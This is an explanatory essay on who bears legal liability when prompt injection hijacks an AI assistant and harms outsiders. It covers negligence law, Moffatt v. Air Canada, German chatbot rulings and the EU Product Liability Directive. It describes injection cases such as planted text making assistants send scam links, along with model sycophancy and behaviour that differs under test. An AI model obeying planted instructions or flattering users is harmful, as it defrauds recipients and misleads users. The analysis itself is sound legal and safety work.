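The model may also lack relevant facts. OpenAI notes that the model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The photographer might already have phoned her contacts, or her email provider might have blocked the messages before anyone saw them.

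Even a low error rate would make most of an assistant's warnings false, as with the Virtual Donkey, and people who received several false ones would learn to ignore the rest. Attackers use fake security alerts as bait, as in Permiso's tests on ChatGPT, and an assistant that often sent genuine alerts would make the fake ones more believable.

These arguments justify letting the user decide, in most cases, whether to warn outsiders, but they do not justify keeping the discovery from her. Telling the photographer is not disloyal, reveals nothing to anyone else, and wastes only a minute of her time if the assistant is mistaken.

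### Whether models act on concern for strangers

A model may not follow its developer's published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and what their models do. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited. OpenAI attributed this partly to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

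Such ratings could also disadvantage outsiders, because only users can give them. The shop's customer never rates the delivery update that contained the false link, and the shopkeeper may well approve of the message because it is well written. Developers would need another way to teach the model that the message was bad, such as training scenarios that include what happened to the recipient.

OpenAI's own results are more encouraging. On the test scenarios it released in March 2026, newer models followed the Model Spec better than older ones. OpenAI believes most of this gain is real, though a small part comes from judging older models by newer rules. But the rules that protect third parties are scattered through the Spec, so higher overall scores don't show that models have become more careful with third parties.

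A model might also behave differently in a test because it doubts that the people it is writing to are real. OpenAI's rules require a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a test. If a model reliably followed this rule, its behaviour in a test would be better evidence of how it treats real people.

Researchers could directly test an email assistant's concern for recipients by giving it the same planted link many times and changing only the information it has about the people on its mailing list. They could then count how often it sent the link, and how often it reported the mistake to its user after discovering it.

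## Who is legally responsible to the people harmed

The law places duties on people and companies, not on AI models. A customer who enters her card details on a false tracking page cannot sue the assistant that sent her the link. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that an AI system has no legal personality in English law, so it cannot be liable. The model's breach of its developer's published rules does not by itself give her a claim either, though her lawyer could cite those rules as evidence of what a careful company would do.

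The customer can sue the attacker for fraud, but attackers tend to be anonymous, in another country or unable to pay. She will therefore look to the business that ran the assistant or the company that developed it. Neither meant to harm her, so she will usually have to show that one of them was careless or supplied a defective product.

### What a negligence claim requires

Negligence is the general law of carelessness. To win a negligence claim, the customer must prove that the shop owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable shop would, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss is of a kind the law compensates.

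A duty of care is usually easy to establish when someone is physically injured. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises the state's Civil Code as making everyone responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill".

Breach depends on what precautions were reasonable, so a successful attack does not by itself prove that the shop was negligent. The customer would have a good case if the shop let its assistant send new links to everyone straight after reading a stranger's email, when a list of approved addresses would have easily prevented the harm. Precautions that are good enough now could seem careless after the industry settles on firmer rules, according to a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit cited by PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments.

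The shop would point out that a criminal planted the text, and someone else's deliberate crime can break the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. But the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, makes an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its room keys on the front desk can't avoid liability by blaming the thief. English courts are slower to hold people responsible for strangers' crimes, though they sometimes do so when the defendant created the danger. Prompt injection fits the American exception well, because the possibility of planted text is the main reason it is careless to let an assistant act freely on outside email.

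### Careless words that cost only money

Another problem for the customer is that she lost money without suffering any injury or property damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. Courts are wary of compensating it when the cause was a careless statement, because any number of people can read a false statement and act on it.

The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm certified a rubber importer's balance sheet, though the importer was insolvent, and supplied 32 copies. The accountants knew that the importer would show the copies to lenders, but not which ones. Ultramares relied on the certificate, lent the importer money and lost it. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim because allowing it could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". It did allow a new trial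 on the fraud claim.

In Britain, the House of Lords extended liability for careless statements in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964). An advertising agency asked whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference. The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost the case, because Heller had given the reference "without responsibility". A notice that an AI assistant may make mistakes is similar to Heller's disclaimer, but British legislation has since limited such disclaimers, especially against consumers.

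Section 552 of the Restatement takes a middle position. It covers people who, in the course of business, carelessly supply false information "for the guidance of others in their business transactions". They are liable only to the person or limited group they meant to inform, or knew the information would reach, and only for losses in the kind of transaction they had in mind. The person harmed must also have been justified in relying on the information.

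The shop's customers come close to meeting this test. The shop knows who they are and writes to them about their own orders, although a court might not consider tracking a parcel a business transaction. Strangers who read a public chatbot's post are much more like the lenders in *Ultramares*. If the planted text copies itself into messages from one person's assistant to the next, the people it reaches are a highly indeterminate class.

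### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the deadline, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

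Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

The tribunal then found that each element of negligent misrepresentation was met. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a service provider dealing with a consumer. The chatbot's statement was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another, and had lost money as a result.

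The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages seem to be C$10 too low, because the two fares in the ruling add up to C$1,640.36 but the tribunal used C$1,630.36.

Air Canada's chatbot was wrong, but nobody had hijacked it. If an attacker had planted the false refund rule in a document the chatbot consulted, the airline would still have owed Moffatt a duty of care, the statement would still have been false, and Moffatt would have had just as much reason to believe it. The dispute would have been about breach, meaning whether the airline had taken reasonable care. The tribunal applied that test even though it also wrote that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, which sounds like liability without fault.

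Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot, restricted who could edit the chatbot's sources and compared its answers with the official policy might win, even if an ingenious attack had got past these precautions. An airline that had let its chatbot read unchecked public comments would probably lose, even if an attacker had caused the wrong answer. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, so they could rule differently.

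### Court rulings in 2025 and 2026

German courts have since held companies responsible for their AI systems' statements in several cases. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich that reached similar results under different laws.

The Hamm case concerned a cosmetic clinic whose two directors appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The clinic's chatbot told people that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed specialist training. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the appeal court ruled in its favour on May 12, 2026.

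The clinic said that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its training material contained no such error and that nobody could have foreseen the answers. The court considered the chatbot a technical tool under the clinic's control. After the complaint, the clinic easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, so it could have done the same before launch. A careful clinic would also have expected patients to ask about its doctors' qualifications.

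The court left open whether a company would be liable for a false statement that a user had provoked with a slanted question. A company whose assistant had been hijacked could try to argue that it isn't liable because planted text is a more extreme form of provocation. But the victim may have asked an innocent question and so, unlike a user who asks a slanted one, would share none of the blame for the false answer.

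In the Munich case, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. The regional court, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction on May 28. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could follow the links to check it. The court found that the summary was Google's own statement because the AI had weighed and arranged the material in its own words and, "above all", had made claims that none of the linked pages contained.

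That last reason would not apply to many hijacks. If an attacker planted the accusation on a web page and the summary repeated it, the claim would be on a linked page. Google would then look more like an ordinary search engine, which German courts hold liable only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. The court's other reason, that the AI composed its own answer, would still count against Google.

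The two German courts each ordered the company in its case to stop making the statements, and such an order does not require proof of fault. Neither court decided whether a victim should receive compensation, and neither ruling is final. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and Security Management, a magazine for security professionals, reports that Google will appeal in Munich.

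At least one court has punished someone for prompt injection. Paganini (2026), in *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*, describes a Connecticut man who was suing a medical group and hid text in a court filing to tell any AI system reading it to side with him. The judge noticed and barred him from filing electronically. The law firm Alston & Bird identifies the case as *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, decided on August 6, 2026. The case was easy because the attacker had put his name on the document, and nobody needed compensation because the attempt failed. No court appears to have ruled yet on a claim by a third party harmed through a hijacked assistant.

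Two pending lawsuits may settle some related legal questions. On September 29, 2026, a public interest group sued OpenAI in California over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that he wants $2,500 in civil penalties for each violation and argues that internet users should not bear the cost of protecting themselves. Both cases concern unsafe tests, not hijacking, so OpenAI has no outside attacker to blame, whereas a shop whose assistant obeyed planted text would have one.

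In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how existing English law applies to harm from AI. The statement does not bind courts. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce concluded that businesses cannot avoid responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, but that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm.

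A developer would find it difficult to argue that a prompt injection attack was unforeseeable, because OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both warned that the problem may never be fully solved. The developer could still plausibly say that it did not foresee a particular use, such as a shop giving its assistant an unrestricted mailing list.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

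Victims can also seek compensation under product liability law. They must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates these rules for software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026 (corrected in May from December 9). Older products stay under the previous rules, but a large enough software update can count as a new product, so many existing assistants could soon fall under the new rules.

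The recitals, or explanatory opening notes, of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) name AI developers as manufacturers and treat software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, a point that was long disputed. A business can be a manufacturer too if it develops an assistant for its own use or sells one under its own name. The small shop might therefore be liable for an assistant it built on somebody else's model, but probably not for one it only subscribed to.

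A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account. Warnings alone cannot make an unsafe product safe. Victims of hijacking benefit especially from the rule that a manufacturer's liability to them stays the same when a third party exploits a weakness that makes the product defective. But a victim's own carelessness, such as failing to install a security update, can reduce her compensation.

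Manufacturers can escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence looks weak for indirect prompt injection, because researchers have been publishing demonstrations of it since 2023. The defence also does not help a manufacturer that knew of a defect but could not fix it. A manufacturer would do better to argue that the public cannot reasonably expect an assistant to resist every attack.

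The rules on evidence should also help victims of a hijacked assistant, who usually have only the message they received. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, such as the assistant's logs. If the technical details still make her case excessively hard to prove, the court can presume that the assistant was defective, or that the defect caused her harm, once she shows that this is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

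The main weakness is the list of losses the Directive covers:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Family photos that malware destroys | Yes, though there may be no loss if a backup restores them for free |
| Files that a programmer uses for work | No |
| Money lost to a scammer | No, because it is pure economic loss |
| Private details that an assistant discloses | No, though data protection law may help |

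Courts have yet to decide whether product liability covers a chatbot's dangerous advice. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product, so a chatbot's developer could argue that a dangerous answer is only information. The patient would reply that the defect is in the software, which let a stranger's text control the answer. Her argument seems stronger, because the recitals list AI systems as software and hold manufacturers responsible for designs that can develop harmful behaviour.

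The Directive exempts free and open-source software, but only when its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free assistant is therefore not liable under the Directive, but a company that builds the volunteer's code into a commercial product can be.

### California's AB 316

California took a smaller step with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which became law in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

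A company in California therefore cannot make the argument that the British Columbia tribunal found remarkable. But the victim must still prove her case. The law lets the defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, and a hijacked assistant's owner would rely on all three. The owner could argue that a criminal made the AI cause the harm, without claiming that the AI acted alone.

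Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the attacker, but a California jury can assign part of the fault to an attacker nobody has caught. Any liable defendant in California generally still has to pay all of the victim's economic losses, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. The difference could be large in a serious medical case.

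### A link, a drug and a software release

**A malicious link from a public assistant.** When scammers got Grok to repeat their links, X was the likely defendant because it ran both the chatbot and the advertising. Duty would be the hardest element to prove, because most victims would have lost only money and the readers of a public thread are the kind of open-ended group that worried the court in *Ultramares*. Someone whose personal files were destroyed by malware would have had a better claim under the new EU rules, if those rules had applied at the time.

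In the United States, X could also invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for information provided by others. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that AI summaries deserve less protection than search results because the AI rewrites what it finds. But Grok rewrote very little and copied the scammers' link accurately, which would help X's defence. The victim's best reply is that the scammers could not have put the link in the advertisement themselves.

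A shop's customer would be in a stronger position than X's users because she has a commercial relationship with the shop, as Moffatt had with Air Canada, and received the link in a message about her own order.

If a hijacked chatbot gives harmful medical advice, the likely defendants are the health service that offers the chatbot, the developer of the model and any doctor who passed the advice on. The restrictions on pure economic loss do not apply if the patient was physically injured. Causation would be the hardest element to prove, because the patient must show that she followed the advice and would have been better off without it. If she tried red ginseng for two months because of planted text, the defendant could argue that her illness was already untreatable, or that she would have put off seeing a doctor anyway.

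The attacker's method also affects who is responsible. In the JAMA Network Open experiment, the researchers altered the patient's message, as malicious software in her browser might. A health service could fairly say that it doesn't control her browser. It would have much less excuse if the attacker had altered a treatment guideline in its own database. A doctor who repeated the assistant's advice would have to meet professional standards, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks professionals can be liable for negligent use of AI.

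**A tampered software release.** After the unauthorised Cline release, a developer could have sued Cline, and perhaps Anthropic as the bot's supplier or GitHub as the registry's owner. Breach of duty would be relatively easy to prove against Cline, which left a security report unanswered for more than five weeks and then deleted the wrong token. It would be harder to show significant damage, because most of those affected apparently had only an unwanted, idle program and a few hours of checking, and courts rarely award much for that.

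If the release had stolen passwords, the losses could have been very large, but many would have been commercial losses that the EU's Directive excludes. Open-source licences also usually disclaim liability. The Directive overrides such terms for the claims it covers, but it would not have helped Cline's users because the release came ten months before the Directive starts to apply.

### Who should bear the cost

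Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so a business would be liable for its assistant's mistakes just as it is for an employee who writes a false summary. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace employees with software to avoid liability for mistakes. The business also chooses what the assistant can read and whom it can write to, and victims can easily identify the business because its name is on the message.

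The comparison with employees is harder to apply after an attack. An employer is usually liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, but a clerk who is fooled by an excellent forgery may have done nothing wrong. A court could ask whether a careful clerk would have been fooled. No careful clerk would send every customer to a new website because of a note addressed to AI models, so the shop would usually be liable under this test. It would have a better defence if the attacker had convincingly forged a notice from its regular courier.

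The strongest objection to making the shop pay is that it can't inspect or retrain the model. One bad mailing could also bankrupt it, which would leave the victims with nothing. Schneier and Sanders say that liability might make some uses of AI unprofitable and that they are "OK with this outcome". That outcome is easier to accept for an AI lawyer than for a shop's delivery updates, which are useful and rarely dangerous.

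Developers are better able to prevent the hijack itself. They train the models, see attacks on many customers and can spread the cost through their prices. If they never had to pay for the harm, they would have less reason to spend money on resisting injections that mostly hurt third parties. Some American courts already seem willing to consider claims against developers as well as the businesses that deploy their tools. PYMNTS describes a case in which a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that its tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it.

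But the owner, not the developer, decides whether to give the assistant a mailing list of 50 people or 50,000. If developers paid for all the harm, owners who set sensible limits would in effect subsidise those who set none, because both would pay the same higher prices. Developers might also withdraw features from everyone.

The last option is to leave the loss with the person who relied on the assistant. Air Canada, the clinic and Google all argued in some form that this person could have checked, and all three lost. The Munich court added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and read every linked page.

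The person who relied on the message should be protected because she often doesn't know an AI wrote it, and even if she does, she can't see what the AI read. Her own conduct should matter only if she ignored a clear danger sign, such as a warning from her bank. The Hamm court's further reason was that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. That is a weaker reason because the claim is doubtful. Reis, Reis and Kunde found that people trusted medical advice less if they thought an AI had been involved.

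The fairest arrangement is probably for the business to compensate the victim first, then recover some or all of the money from the developer if the model was less secure than promised. That way, the victim would not have to work out which company's mistake let the attack through. The EU's Directive similarly lets a victim claim the full amount of any loss it covers from any liable manufacturer, and leaves the companies to divide the cost. For other losses, the business would depend on its contract with the developer, and small businesses can rarely negotiate one.

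None of these rules helps much if suing costs more than the victim lost. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, won C$812.02 in a decision issued 15 months after buying the first ticket. If an attacker steals a little from each of several thousand people, few of them will have enough reason to sue. Public bodies and associations can sue on their behalf, as in Hamm and California. But the Hamm court awarded the association only an injunction and €260 in costs, and California's civil penalties would go to public funds. The EU's Directive allows someone to claim compensation on behalf of many victims, but not for money lost to a scammer, which is what victims of a malicious link usually lose.
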